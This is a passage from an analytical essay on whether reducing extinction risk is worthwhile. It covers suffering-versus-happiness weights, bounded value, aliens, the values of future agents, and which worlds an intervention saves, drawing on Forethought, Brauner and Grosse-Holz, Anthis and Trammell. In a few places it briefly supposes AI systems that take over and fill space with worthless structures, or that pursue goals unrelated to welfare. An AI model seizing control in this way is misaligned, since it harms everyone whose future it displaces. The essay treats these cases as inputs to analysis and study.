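A stricter version holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture-level suffering, which no finite b/g can represent. Almost any future large enough to interest our donor would contain somebody in agony, so almost none would count as good, and p would fall to nearly zero. The obvious objection is that we routinely accept small risks of agony for ordinary benefits. Governments build roads knowing that some strangers will burn to death on them, and few people think road-building should stop. A defender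 can reply that governments are wrong, or that roads also prevent agony by getting people to hospital, but the second reply justifies roads only if they prevent more agony than they cause, which hardly anyone has calculated.

An older idea, common in Buddhism and Epicureanism, is that happiness is just the absence of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates it with a thousand monks in flawless contentment, whose temple will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. Pressing a button would give them extreme euphoria until then. Pressing it seems nice but not important, whereas turning mild pain into agony for a thousand people would be monstrous. If contentment is as good as things get and is worth no more than an empty universe, g is zero and no future is good. But the example is also consistent with contentment being very good and euphoria adding little to it, in which case a universe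 full of contented monks would be well worth having.

These cases make a weight above 1 reasonable but don't determine its exact value. For many decisions, a rough estimate is enough. For example, a donor who thinks that p is 90%, and that good and bad futures are pure and of equal size, only needs to decide whether the weight is above or below 9.

### A ceiling on goodness and no floor under badness

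The weights discussed so far stay the same however large the future becomes. But many people think that extra goodness eventually adds less and less value, while extra badness keeps counting in full. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any one time, free from war and unnecessary suffering. It can't imagine a future so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, would be better than a guarantee of this utopia. An upper limit on value would explain that judgment. Such a limit can be modelled by adding up everyone's wellbeing and then applying a function that always rises but levels off towards a maximum.

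To argue that there is no matching limit on how bad a future can be, Forethought imagines an "infernotopia", in which the resources of the whole solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen, or create a technology that will either bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering begins or make the infernotopia ten times as populous. If ten times the population is ten times as bad, the technology is worth creating only when the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (Forethought states the condition as a chance below 0.1, which makes sense only as the chance of the larger infernotopia.) Forethought argues that the first infernotopia, however bad, could always be made twice as bad by making it much bigger.

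There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star is almost as good as a future can be, filling all the others with happy people adds almost nothing, while filling them with torment multiplies the badness by 10²². The ratio b/g for the worst future is then about 10²², so K would be negative if that future had more than a one in 10²² chance of happening, even if every other future in which humanity survives were a utopia.

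The exact value of the best future does not matter much. If it were worth a million common-sense utopias, the threshold would rise to one in 10¹⁶, which is still extremely small. It is also hard to deny that the worst future is likely enough to meet the threshold. The original threshold, one in 10²², is about the chance of guessing which star system someone is thinking of, out of all those within reach. Nobody knows enough about the distant future to rule anything out with that much confidence.

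The premise about how quickly badness grows is the weak one. Badness can be unlimited and still grow slowly. Going from one star system to 10²² takes 22 tenfold increases, so the result depends heavily on how much worse each increase makes things. The table assumes, for illustration, that a hell around one star is as bad as the best future is good.

| Each tenfold increase in size makes a hell | Chance of a painless end needed to create the technology | Chance of the worst future that makes K negative |
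|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | 90% | 1 in 10²² |
| 2 times as bad | 50% | about 1 in 4 million |
| 1.5 times as bad | 33% | about 1 in 7,500 |

Badness is unbounded in all of these rows. A hell can always become twice as bad in each of them, so that claim can't by itself support the figure of one in 10²². That figure requires strict proportionality across 22 orders of magnitude, and intuitions about a single tenfold step are weak evidence for that. Someone who would create the technology at even odds is in the middle row, where the worst future would need a chance of about one in 4 million. That is still a low threshold, but one could at least debate whether the chance is that high.

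The argument is also hard to reconcile with the usual motive for a ceiling. People adopt one partly so that a minute chance of a colossal payoff can't override everything else, but without a floor, a minute chance of a colossal disaster still can. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a theory that prevents both. It values the variety of experiences as well as their amount, so each further near-copy of an experience adds less, and by default it treats positive and negative experiences alike. The drawback is that once a hell contains enough of some kind of torment, further victims of the same torment make almost no difference. Forethought concedes that the theory's implications for some very negative worlds are hard to accept, but thinks something similar is unavoidable for any view on which tiny chances don't dominate. That seems right, so a donor has to accept either that further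 victims can hardly matter or that minute risks of hell override everything else.

The argument also depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, everyone else in the universe counts too. If there are vast numbers of aliens, our entire future would change the total only slightly, and even a flattening curve is almost straight over a short stretch. Tarsney and Thomas prove for several families of views that, as the population our choices don't affect gets larger, rankings of what we can affect converge with those of a view that simply adds up value. If that holds here, 10²² utopias are worth vastly more than one, g grows along with b, and the argument fails. Tarsney and Thomas also argue that the unaffected population, including all the animals that have ever lived, is substantially larger than the present and near-future human population. But a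 civilisation spread over 10²² star systems would dwarf everything that has lived on Earth, so g would grow along with b only if the universe were full of aliens.

Even that fails if happiness and suffering are valued by separate functions, which Forethought regards as more natural. The aliens' happiness would already have brought the value of happiness close to its ceiling, so ours would add almost nothing, while our suffering would count in full. The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes, which excludes the aliens. But with separate functions and strict proportionality, one star system of torment would cancel the value of a civilisation that was wonderful everywhere else.

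The argument for a negative K therefore succeeds under one set of assumptions: goodness has a low ceiling, badness grows in proportion to size, and either the two are counted separately or the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution. Forethought presents the result as an objection to bounded views, and it is more convincing as an objection than as a reason to think survival is bad. It is a separate question whether someone who accepts all of these assumptions should want to raise extinction risk.

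### What extinction leaves behind

Setting the value of extinction at zero assumes that nobody else would use what we leave behind. Forethought makes this assumption by counting an outcome as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. If extinction instead leaves behind something worth D, as in the correction to Guthmann's condition, the break-even probability p* becomes (b + D)/(g + b). With illustrative values of g = 100, b = 40 and D = 20, p* rises from 29% to 43%.

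Earth will be habitable for hundreds of millions of years more, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation here if only humans died out. Since x covers only the loss of Earth-originating civilisation, this possibility lowers x but does not change D. If a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing every human, and the chance of a successor species is 60%, the pandemic adds 0.4 percentage points to x. Aliens might also settle our part of the cosmos in our absence, and Forethought puts the chance of that at about even. Both of Forethought's estimates are guesses, with no calculation behind them.

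Forethought gives a formula for the effect of aliens on F, the expected value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one:

F = (f − fA/2)/(f* − fA/2)

Here f is the expected value of our future before allowing for aliens, and f* is the value of the best feasible future. A is the expected fraction of the resources we would have used that aliens would use if we were gone. The formula assumes that we and the aliens would split contested resources evenly and put them to equally valuable use on average, and that value is proportional to resources. If f = 0.1, f* = 1 and A = 0.5, then fA/2 is 0.025 and F is 0.075/0.975, or about 0.077. Without aliens, F would be 0.1.

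On those assumptions the formula seems to understate the effect. Suppose A is 1, so that aliens would use everything we would have used just as well as we would. Our survival should then make no difference, but the numerator is still half of f, because it subtracts what the aliens lose to us and leaves out what we lose to them. If we count both losses, the region is worth f with our survival, because we and the aliens together use all of it, and fA without it. Survival therefore adds f(1 − A), which is 0.05 in the example. The best feasible future adds 0.725 on the same accounting, so F is about 0.069. The effect is in the same direction as Forethought's, but it halves the value of survival, whereas the published numerator reduces it by a quarter.

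Shifting loses less value because we would still control three-quarters of the resources in the example, so making our future good instead of bad would keep three-quarters of its value. In the original illustration, asteroid surveys must therefore gain about 2.6 points for each point of shifting, up from about 1.7.

Equal quality is the assumption most open to doubt, since nobody has evidence about the values of aliens. If they would get three times as much value from each unit of resources as we would, survival adds nothing in this example, even though our own future is worth having. If they would do as much harm per unit as we would do good, survival is worth 0.1 instead of 0.05, because our presence keeps them out of some of the region. A donor who gives great weight to suffering and thinks humans are kinder than the average spacefaring species could value survival for that reason alone.

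The cause of extinction matters too. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave the resources for others. Forethought points out that AI systems that took over and spread worthless structures through space would displace aliens who might have used those resources well. If such systems split the contested resources evenly with the aliens, only 0.025 of value would remain in the example, compared with 0.05 after the pandemic. Preventing the takeover would then gain 0.075, which is 50% more than preventing the pandemic would.

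## Estimating how likely a surviving future is to be good

Once a donor has decided how much suffering counts against happiness, estimating p means predicting how the future will go. Optimists often don't make that prediction. Mogensen notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and that Ord describes humanity's potential without claiming that we will fulfil it. A pessimist can agree that we have this potential and still expect us not to fulfil it.

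Mogensen cites one pessimist, David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, whatever the future holds. That is an ethical view rather than a prediction, so it belongs with the weights in the previous section. Todd May, by contrast, takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because people torment so many animals and will probably continue to. His worry depends on a forecast, so evidence can count for or against it.

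The forecast depends on what "surviving" means. Mogensen suggests choosing a date, assuming that people are still here then, and asking how things will go afterwards. A date in the fairly near future makes sense because we have more control over survival in the near term, and nuclear weapons and later technologies may make this period unusually dangerous. The estimate still has to allow for the possibility that people die out after that date.

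The estimate also depends on how people survive. Mogensen points out that people who narrowly escape extinction might still die out soon afterwards from the same cause, as someone hit by a bus might live for a few weeks before dying of the injuries. A donor who pays to deflect an asteroid should instead imagine a future in which the asteroid never hits.

Every being that matters morally, human or not, counts towards the total. But wild animals that would exist with or without civilisation cancel out, so animals affect whether a future is good only through the difference that people make to them.

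### Extrapolating from life today

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in detail that survival is worth having. They first consider what would happen if civilisation spread through space much as it is now.

In surveys Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, more than half the people in nearly every country say they are very or rather happy, and Americans who reported their mood during the day averaged 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. This is moderate evidence at best that most people's lives go well. Miserable people may stay alive for their children's sake or because they fear hell, and people who report being content haven't necessarily weighed their pleasure against their pain.

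Violence, disease and poverty have declined, so human lives may keep improving. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) lists arguments on both sides and gives several reasons for caution about this inference. Reported happiness in the US General Social Survey has barely changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some moral progress was also economically useful, as when wider human rights enlarged the labour supply, so it is weak evidence about how people will treat beings they can profit from mistreating. And many people in the past would have disliked how morality changed after they died, but people who judge history by their own society's values will tend to see improvement.

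Animals make the extrapolation much harder. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every person there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. They think the average life on a factory farm is probably worse than no life, and that the same may be true in the wild, where most small animals die young and painfully.

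Their model of this future gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. For example, suppose a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect, and there are 100,000 insects for each person. Weighted by neuron count, the insects together matter a tenth as much as the person. Weighted by the square root, each insect matters a thousandth as much as the person, so together they matter 100 times as much. If the person's life counts as +1 and each insect's life is as bad as the person's is good, the total is +0.9 with the first weighting and −99 with the second.

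At today's ratio of at least 100 million insects per person, the insects in this illustration would dominate even by neuron count. So for the outcome to be good, people would have to leave most of the insects behind or improve the insects' lives. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* warns that even if humans stay in control, settlers might take wild animals with them to make other planets habitable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect there to be fewer animals per person in the future. They also expect factory farming to shrink as concern for animals grows and meat substitutes get cheaper, although meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years.

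They rightly conclude that extrapolation doesn't settle whether the future would be good. The uncertainty is greater than the neuron example suggests, because 200 years of industry is a tiny sample from which to project 500 million years on Earth, let alone longer in space.

### What future agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on the aims of whoever controls the future, because they expect these agents to have far more powerful tools than we do. The important preferences are "other-regarding" ones, which are about how the world should be even where it doesn't affect the agent who holds them.

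Compared with the preferences we would have after ideal reflection, those of future agents could be parallel (they value what we would value), orthogonal (they care about things that are neutral to us) or anti-parallel (they seek what we would want to prevent). Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that the first two are both likely and the last is very unlikely. Future agents who reflect on morality will have more time, knowledge and intelligence than we have, which should bring many of them towards the conclusions we would reach. Those who don't reflect may end up with any preferences, but there are vastly more ways to want something unrelated to happiness than to want its opposite. For example, an AI system that cared only about making paperclips would have no particular aversion to happy lives.

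Most people today would prefer others to be happy, all else equal, and societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them. This supports Forethought's expectation that more agents will try to maximise the good than the bad.

Indifferent agents can do enormous harm. Nobody invented factory farming to hurt animals. Anthis observes that this supports both optimism and pessimism about the future, because it suggests that people mean well but also that meaning well doesn't prevent terrible suffering. Even people with compatible aims can work against each other. Conservationists don't want wild animals to suffer, but they protect habitats that someone worried about wild animal suffering might prefer to shrink.

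Greater intelligence may not make a good future much more likely either. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that many brilliant people know how much suffering meat causes and still eat it. A donor with unusual values also can't rely much on other people's reflection. If most thoughtful people would accept some agony in exchange for a flourishing galaxy, a donor who rejects that trade should expect them to create a future the donor considers bad.

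So the argument about preferences sets only wide limits on p. Suppose 30% of surviving futures belong to agents with values parallel to ours, 5% to agents with opposed values, and 65% to agents with unrelated values. If every parallel future is good and every opposed future is bad, p could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on how many of the unrelated futures are good.

### Whether competition would remove good values

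Agents with good values might also lose to agents who care only about expansion. Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two neighbouring civilisations starting to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, producing little or even negative welfare.

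Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can keep up with the Locusts by spreading first and creating happy lives later. Both civilisations would use self-replicating probes, which must already carry huge amounts of data for navigation and construction. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that data and slow the probes by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. These figures are guesses, but even if the slowdown were a million times greater, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light years behind.

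Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years can ever be reached. The race therefore ends before a tiny handicap matters, whereas any handicap would eventually decide an endless race. Digital probes could also check their instructions against spare copies, so their goals would mutate much less easily than genes do.

One commenter objected that waiting so long would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Another feared that settlers would have to spend everything on defence, and that the probes might suffer. Shulman answered that threatened settlers could use their resources quickly, and that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. The commenter then conceded that he might have been too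 pessimistic.

This is a strong reply to the fear that competition will remove every value except growth. However, it applies equally to settlers who want to create misery, since they too could spread first and pursue their real aim later. It shows that values can last, so it raises p only if more settlers start out kind than cruel.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that Paul Christiano likewise argues that competition will favour patience over selfishness, because altruists who care about the long term have good reason to gather power first. Competition that favours patience could also favour patient tyrants. Brian Tomasik accepts Christiano's reasoning but doubts that such altruists would beat governments and corporations with shorter horizons. He says humane values have only a mild influence today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

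### Beings made for use

Indifference is most dangerous to beings that cannot protect themselves. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that future agents might create vast numbers of sentient "tools", such as robots, or minds simulated for experiments and entertainment. If so, these beings could far outnumber the agents who control them, and a future could be bad even if every powerful agent were happy.

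Nobody knows what the lives of designed minds would be like by default. These minds wouldn't have been through the natural selection that may have made animal pain more intense than animal pleasure. Anthis notes that builders might be able to make tools that cannot suffer, although this depends on whether suffering is useful for the work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that builders could remove most suffering without losing much productivity, in which case even a little concern for these minds would prevent much of their suffering.

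Farm animals show why that might not be enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite evidence, which they caution is limited, that most people worldwide say they care about farm animals. If this concern is real, it hasn't stopped factory farming. Anthis adds that cooperation may not protect small, strange minds with nothing to offer in return, and that people have so far shown very little concern for them.

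The best reply is that although tools would be designed for their tasks, some agents might create minds designed for joy, which could produce welfare more efficiently. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a little of that experience is intensely good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that minds designed for welfare could be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing it.

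Suppose half of all resources go to tools with slightly bad lives, which produce −1 value per unit of resources. Another 1% goes to minds designed for joy, at +1,000 per unit, and 0.1% goes to minds designed for suffering, at −1,000. The total is −0.5 + 10 − 1 = 8.5, so the future is good even though tools use fifty times as many resources as joyful minds. If the designed minds produced only +10 and −10 per unit, the total would be −0.41, and the future would be bad.

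Some people would not count those joyful minds as very valuable, because they think a good life needs friendship, achievement, freedom and much else besides pleasure, whereas agony is bad by itself. Anthis lists this as the "complexity asymmetry", the idea that good things may be harder to make than bad ones because they need more ingredients. A donor who believes this should use a lower efficiency figure for good minds than for bad ones, and will therefore consider fewer futures good.

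### Conflict and cruelty

Some future agents might create suffering on purpose. Anthis lists possible motives including revenge, religion, sadism, war games and threats. For example, an agent might threaten to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival gives up territory. Agents might prevent such threats by committing in advance never to give in, and a threat can work without being carried out.

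Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect conflict to use few resources, because compromise usually leaves all sides better off. They add that a civilisation that avoids extinction for long enough to settle space is probably well coordinated. That seems likely, but a well-coordinated civilisation could still be bad. For example, a permanent dictatorship could prevent wars and pandemics very effectively, and the people and animals under its control might still have terrible lives.

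Deliberate cruelty will probably be much rarer than indifference, but it deserves a separate estimate. Someone who wants to cause suffering can design minds for that purpose, and would produce far more suffering per unit of resources than someone who neglects the welfare of their tools.

### Published estimates

The published figures are mostly about whether K is positive, not how likely a surviving future is to be good. For example, a donor who is certain that p is 60% and that good and bad futures are equally large is 100% confident that K is positive.

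Anthis scored each argument in his table as evidence for or against a positive expected value, then combined his own and other people's scores in several ways. In the 2022 essay, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how the total varies with the scores and the method of combining them, so the 30% of totals that were positive is not an estimate of p. He advises treating all such estimates very skeptically.

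Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, for a challenge in which they had agreed to argue the opposing side. Afterwards they gave their own credences that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. One said 85%, another 50%, and a third 55% assuming classical utilitarianism is true. A fourth said 95% for extinction caused by AI and 75% for other causes.

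The remaining author gave 30% for a hypothetical button that lowers extinction risk and changes nothing else, but 75% for real efforts taken together. Most of the difference came from work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and might also prevent vast suffering. Only the 30% is directly about K, because real efforts also change the mix of surviving futures. The group had little background in the subject, and five people can't represent expert opinion.

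### Counting each piece of evidence once

Factory farming appears under four headings in Anthis's table, as evidence of humanity's record of harm, the damage that people's intentions can do, the limits of good intentions, and the narrowness of past progress. A donor who scores each heading separately may count the same fact four times.

Suppose the donor starts with even odds that a surviving future will be good, and thinks a species heading for a good future is half as likely to invent factory farming as one heading for a bad future. Counting this evidence once changes the odds from 1:1 to 1:2, which makes p 33%. Counting it four times makes the odds 1:16 and p only 6%.

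Anthis avoids counting the same evidence more than once by dividing each piece among the headings according to how well it fits them. If factory farming should halve the odds and fits all four headings equally well, each heading gets a quarter of its weight. Each then multiplies the odds by about 0.84, so the four together multiply them by 0.5.

Dividing the evidence doesn't account for arguments that depend on each other. For example, Shulman's argument is a reason for optimism only if kind settlers are more common than cruel ones, which is the conclusion of the argument about preferences. Such links are easier to track if we ask who will shape the future, and then how likely the future is to be good in each case. The numbers in this table are illustrative judgements for a donor who gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

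| Who shapes the future | Chance, given survival | Chance that the future is good | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring agents, who value the welfare of all sentient beings | 35% | 95% | 33.25% |
| Selfish agents, who treat each other well but ignore the beings they use | 40% | 55% | 22% |
| Agents with goals unrelated to anyone's welfare | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Cruel agents, or agents in lasting conflict | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

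The total is 63.5%. Each piece of evidence now affects one part of the estimate. Factory farming is a reason to think that selfish agents are common compared with caring ones. Evidence that artificial workers can't suffer would raise the chance of a good future under selfish agents, but wouldn't make caring agents more likely. Shulman's argument is a reason not to reduce the estimated share of either caring or cruel agents to allow for competition.

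### When extreme futures matter more than common ones

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say in a footnote that their optimism doesn't require most futures to be good, because they think the good futures will contain much more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. They expect agents who share our reflected values to use many resources to create what we care about, while agents who are selfish or have unrelated goals will use most resources for things that are neutral to us. The value of those agents' futures will therefore be relatively close to zero, whether positive or negative.

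Suppose a good future under caring agents is worth 100, a bad future under cruel agents is worth −100, and every other future is worth +1 or −1. With the chances in the table, K is 28.5. The average good future is worth about 53 and the average bad one about −14, so the break-even probability, p*, is only 21%.

Suppose the donor becomes more pessimistic about sentient tools and lowers the chance of a good future under selfish agents from 55% to 20%. This reduces p from 63.5% to 49.5%, but K only falls from 28.5 to 28.2. If the donor instead decides that cruel futures would be worth −1,000, p stays at 63.5% while K falls to −14. In this example, K stays positive as long as a cruel future is less than about seven times as bad as a caring future is good.

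In Pilz and colleagues' critique, one author reached a similar view after trying to make the strongest case for extinction. That author thought the most extreme outcomes would determine the expected value. An advanced AI that deliberately maximised what is good seemed much more likely than one that deliberately maximised what is bad, which the author found hard to imagine.

The conclusion assumes that agents who aim at good or bad outcomes produce far more of them than indifferent agents do by accident. If designed minds were only slightly more efficient than sentient tools, the common futures would matter most again. The conclusion also depends on the donor's ethics. If the donor thinks there is a low limit to how good a future can be, so that a caring future is worth 2 instead of 100 while a cruel one is still worth −100, K in the example is −4 even though p is still 63.5%.

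### A range for p

The least certain numbers in the table are the share of futures shaped by caring agents and the chance that selfish agents produce a good future. If caring agents shape only 20% of futures, selfish agents shape 55%, and a fifth of the selfish futures are good, p is 38%. If caring agents shape half of futures, selfish agents shape a quarter, and four-fifths of the selfish futures are good, p is 76%. A reasonable range for a donor with equal weights is about 40% to 75%. This range is based more on judgement than measurement. Someone who thinks cruel agents or uncontrolled AI systems are much more likely than the table assumes could defend a lower figure.

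If good and bad futures are equally large on average, p* is 50%, which is inside the range, so the donor can't be sure that survival is worth having. If good futures are usually much larger, as in the example with a p* of 21%, K is positive and the exact value of p matters less.

A donor who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness should use lower figures. If the chance of a good future falls to 70% under caring agents, 10% under selfish agents and those with unrelated goals, and zero under cruel ones, p is about 30%. But p might be higher if the universe already contains suffering that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility should matter especially to people focused on preventing suffering, but they call the topic highly speculative.

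Several kinds of evidence could narrow the range of estimates. Research on whether artificial minds can feel, and what makes their experiences good or bad, would help show how futures under selfish agents might turn out. Studies of whether people from different cultures reach similar moral conclusions after long reflection would test the argument for parallel preferences. Progress on keeping AI systems under human control would change the share of futures shaped by unrelated goals.

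Farming could show in practice how much good a little concern does. If substitutes became as cheap and tasty as meat and factory farming soon ended, we would have more reason to expect people to treat other powerless beings well when doing so requires little sacrifice. If factory farms survived despite such substitutes, p should fall. Evidence about how often people with unchecked power cause suffering for its own sake would barely change p, because cruel agents shape so few of the futures in the table, but it could change the sign of K.

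## Estimating what an intervention changes

Estimates of p and K describe how the future would go without the donor. The donor also needs to know what a particular project would change.

### Splitting the effect in two

In its critique of Maxipok, Forethought gives a formula for projects that change both the chance of survival and the value of what survives. The gain from an action is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

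The subscript x labels the donor's action, and b labels the baseline, in which the donor wastes the money. These differ from the x and b in earlier sections. P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if none happens. If another funder would have paid for the project anyway, P_b and K_b already include the project's effects, so the donor gains almost nothing by paying first.

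Forethought calls the first term existential impact. It is the value the project would add by making survival more likely if the value of surviving futures stayed the same. The other term, trajectory impact, is the change in the value of surviving futures multiplied by the chance of survival.

In Forethought's example, a strong world government ends the 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, which raises P from 0.99 to 1, but its permanent authoritarian control lowers K from 100 to 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the net impact of forming the government is −4. If K still fell by 5%, the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

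The result depends heavily on the assumption that the 5% loss is permanent. If the future lasts a million equally valuable years but the authoritarian controls collapse after a thousand, the loss is 5% of a thousandth of the future, or 0.005, and the government is well worth forming. So the donor has to estimate how large each effect would be and how long it would last.

How much of a project's total gain counts as survival and how much as quality depends on the formula used to divide it. Suppose a project raises P from 0.5 to 1 and K from 10 to 20, for a total gain of 15. Forethought's formula attributes 5 to survival and 10 to quality. If we valued the extra survival at the new K instead of the old one, survival would get 10 and quality 5. The choice hardly matters for small changes (the world government's two terms would be 0.95 and −4.95), but for large ones there is no fact about how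 much of the gain came from survival.

Forethought's P also includes permanent dystopias, which have a value of about zero in the formula. As in Ord's model, this assumption fails if their value is negative. Using s instead of P avoids the problem, because dystopias then count in K.

### Which worlds a project saves

K_b is an average over all the worlds that would survive without the donor's help. The worlds a project rescues would otherwise have ended, and they may differ from that average. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, illustrates this with two hypotheses about human psychology. Under the first, violence keeps declining until humanity is permanently at peace. Under the second, some impulsiveness and anger always remain and keep causing mass torture and world wars. If the future is very good under the peaceful hypothesis and very bad under the violent one, the chance that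 a war will end civilisation is a consolation, because such a war would act as a "fuse" that cuts the very bad future short.

This can happen even when the future is good on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the peaceful hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true and would make the future worth 100, while the violent one has a 30% chance and would make it worth −50. War ends civilisation in 1% of peaceful worlds and 20% of violent ones. The expected value of the future is then 0.7 × 0.99 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 50 = 57.3. If a donor could abolish the risk of war and change nothing else, the expected value would fall to 70 − 15 = 55. The donor would save civilisation in about 7% of cases, but about nine in ten of those cases are violent worlds.

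Asteroids hit peaceful and violent worlds equally often, so deflecting one saves an average world. Trammell concludes that a donor might reasonably fund asteroid defence but oppose groups such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear war. A donor who thinks the future is worth having on either hypothesis might still put more money into reducing one risk than the other.

Forethought's *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) has an example in which every future is good. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, and its future, if it survives, is worth 19% of the best feasible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk, and its future is worth 1%. If a donor learns that a catastrophe would have happened without their help, there is a 95% chance that this world is badly run, because catastrophes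 are 19 times as common in badly run worlds. The expected value of its future is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Forethought compares this with the 10% average of the two kinds of world and concludes that raising the chance of survival is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

The fall is a little larger, because the 10% figure weights both kinds of world equally, while K is an average over surviving worlds, and well-run worlds survive more often. They make up 49 of every 80 surviving worlds, so K is about 12%, and a rescued world is worth less than a sixth of that.

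The two-part formula gives the correct total in this case, but its terms are easy to misread. If a project removed all the risk in Forethought's example, P would rise from 0.8 to 1, and K would fall from about 12 to 10 because the average would now include all the badly run worlds. Existential impact would be +2.41 and trajectory impact −2.03, for a net gain of 0.38. A donor who calculated only the first term would overstate the gain sixfold, and one who took the negative second term as evidence of harm would be mistaken, because the project makes no world worse.

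If a hazard is fairly unlikely in every kind of world, the odds that a world rescued from it is good can be estimated by dividing the odds that a surviving future is good by how many times more likely the hazard is in worlds heading for a bad future. In the original illustration (p = 75%, g = 100, b = 40), the odds that a surviving future is good are 3 to 1. If a certain kind of war is four times as likely in worlds heading for a bad future, the odds for the rescued worlds are 3 to 4, so 43% of them are good. A point of survival gained by preventing that war is worth 0.20, compared with 0.65 for a point gained by deflecting asteroids. Preventing the war does harm only if it is more than 7.5 times as likely in worlds heading for a bad future.

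Ratios that high seem hard to defend for most hazards. One commenter on Trammell's post pointed out that much of the risk of catastrophe comes from accidents, which are little guide to how violent people are. Trammell answered that an organisation still saves violent worlds disproportionately if any of its work prevents deliberate attacks, but he granted that there may be little difference between the Nuclear Threat Initiative and asteroid deflection. Another commenter questioned whether human nature is fixed enough for the argument. If behaviour depends on circumstances and differs greatly between people, one leader who would have started a nuclear war is weak evidence about how anybody will behave in ten thousand years.

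So for a donor with the original numbers, this adjustment will usually reduce the value of survival work without making it negative. For a donor with a lower p, a smaller adjustment can make it negative. At p = 40%, the odds are 2 to 3, and a ratio of only 1.7 is enough to make the rescue harmful.

Some projects save better worlds than average. Trammell mentions efforts to widen the range of beings that people care about. If these efforts reduce the risk of war only by making people kinder, then people are kinder in the worlds they save. Forethought's *Supplement* gives a different counterexample, which concerns the limit on how much capability AI developers can get from a given amount of computation. If the limit is very high, AI systems will become dangerous faster, which makes an AI takeover more likely, but the same computation could also produce more of whatever is valuable. Suppose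 a high limit means a 30% risk of takeover and a future worth 30, a low limit means a 10% risk and a future worth 10, and the two limits are equally likely. Surviving worlds are then worth about 19 on average, while worlds rescued from takeover are worth 25 on average.

Forethought calls the matter debatable but thinks the argument from badly run worlds is the stronger of the two, because it is unclear how closely computational limits are related to either risk or value. One reader of Trammell's post had used this kind of reasoning in many places but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion. That may be common when people apply it to technologies that don't exist yet. It is more useful for comparing asteroids with wars, where the direction of the difference is fairly clear.

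### Where the saved probability goes

All of this assumes that a world saved from extinction then has a long future of some kind. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) develops the doubt he raised with OscarD. He starts from a calculation he once accepted. A dollar spent well might reduce near-term risk by about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and the future might contain 10⁵² lives in expectation, so a dollar would save more than 10³⁹ lives in expectation. Grilo objects that this multiplication is valid only if the probability removed from extinction spreads over all the other futures, including the astronomically large ones. He expects nearly all of it to go to futures that are barely better than extinction, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

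To show how much this matters, he imagines 101 possible futures, numbered 0 to 100, where future i is worth 10^i − 1. Future 0 is extinction this year and is worth nothing, future 1 is worth 9, and future 100 is worth nearly 10¹⁰⁰. If a project shifts a 1% probability from future 0 entirely to future 1, the gain is 0.09, however valuable the average future is.

This is arithmetically correct, but it needs a reason why the probability would stop at future 1. A commenter, tobycrisford, pointed out that if preventing extinction in 2025 leaves the chance of a long future unchanged, it must make extinction in 2026 or soon after more likely, even among worlds that survive 2025. He saw no reason to expect that, since people who have learned to manage a danger one year should be no worse at it the next. Grilo accepted the implication but said he didn't expect people to get worse at managing risks.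 His claim was that moving probability a short distance is much easier than moving it a long way, as with physical mass.

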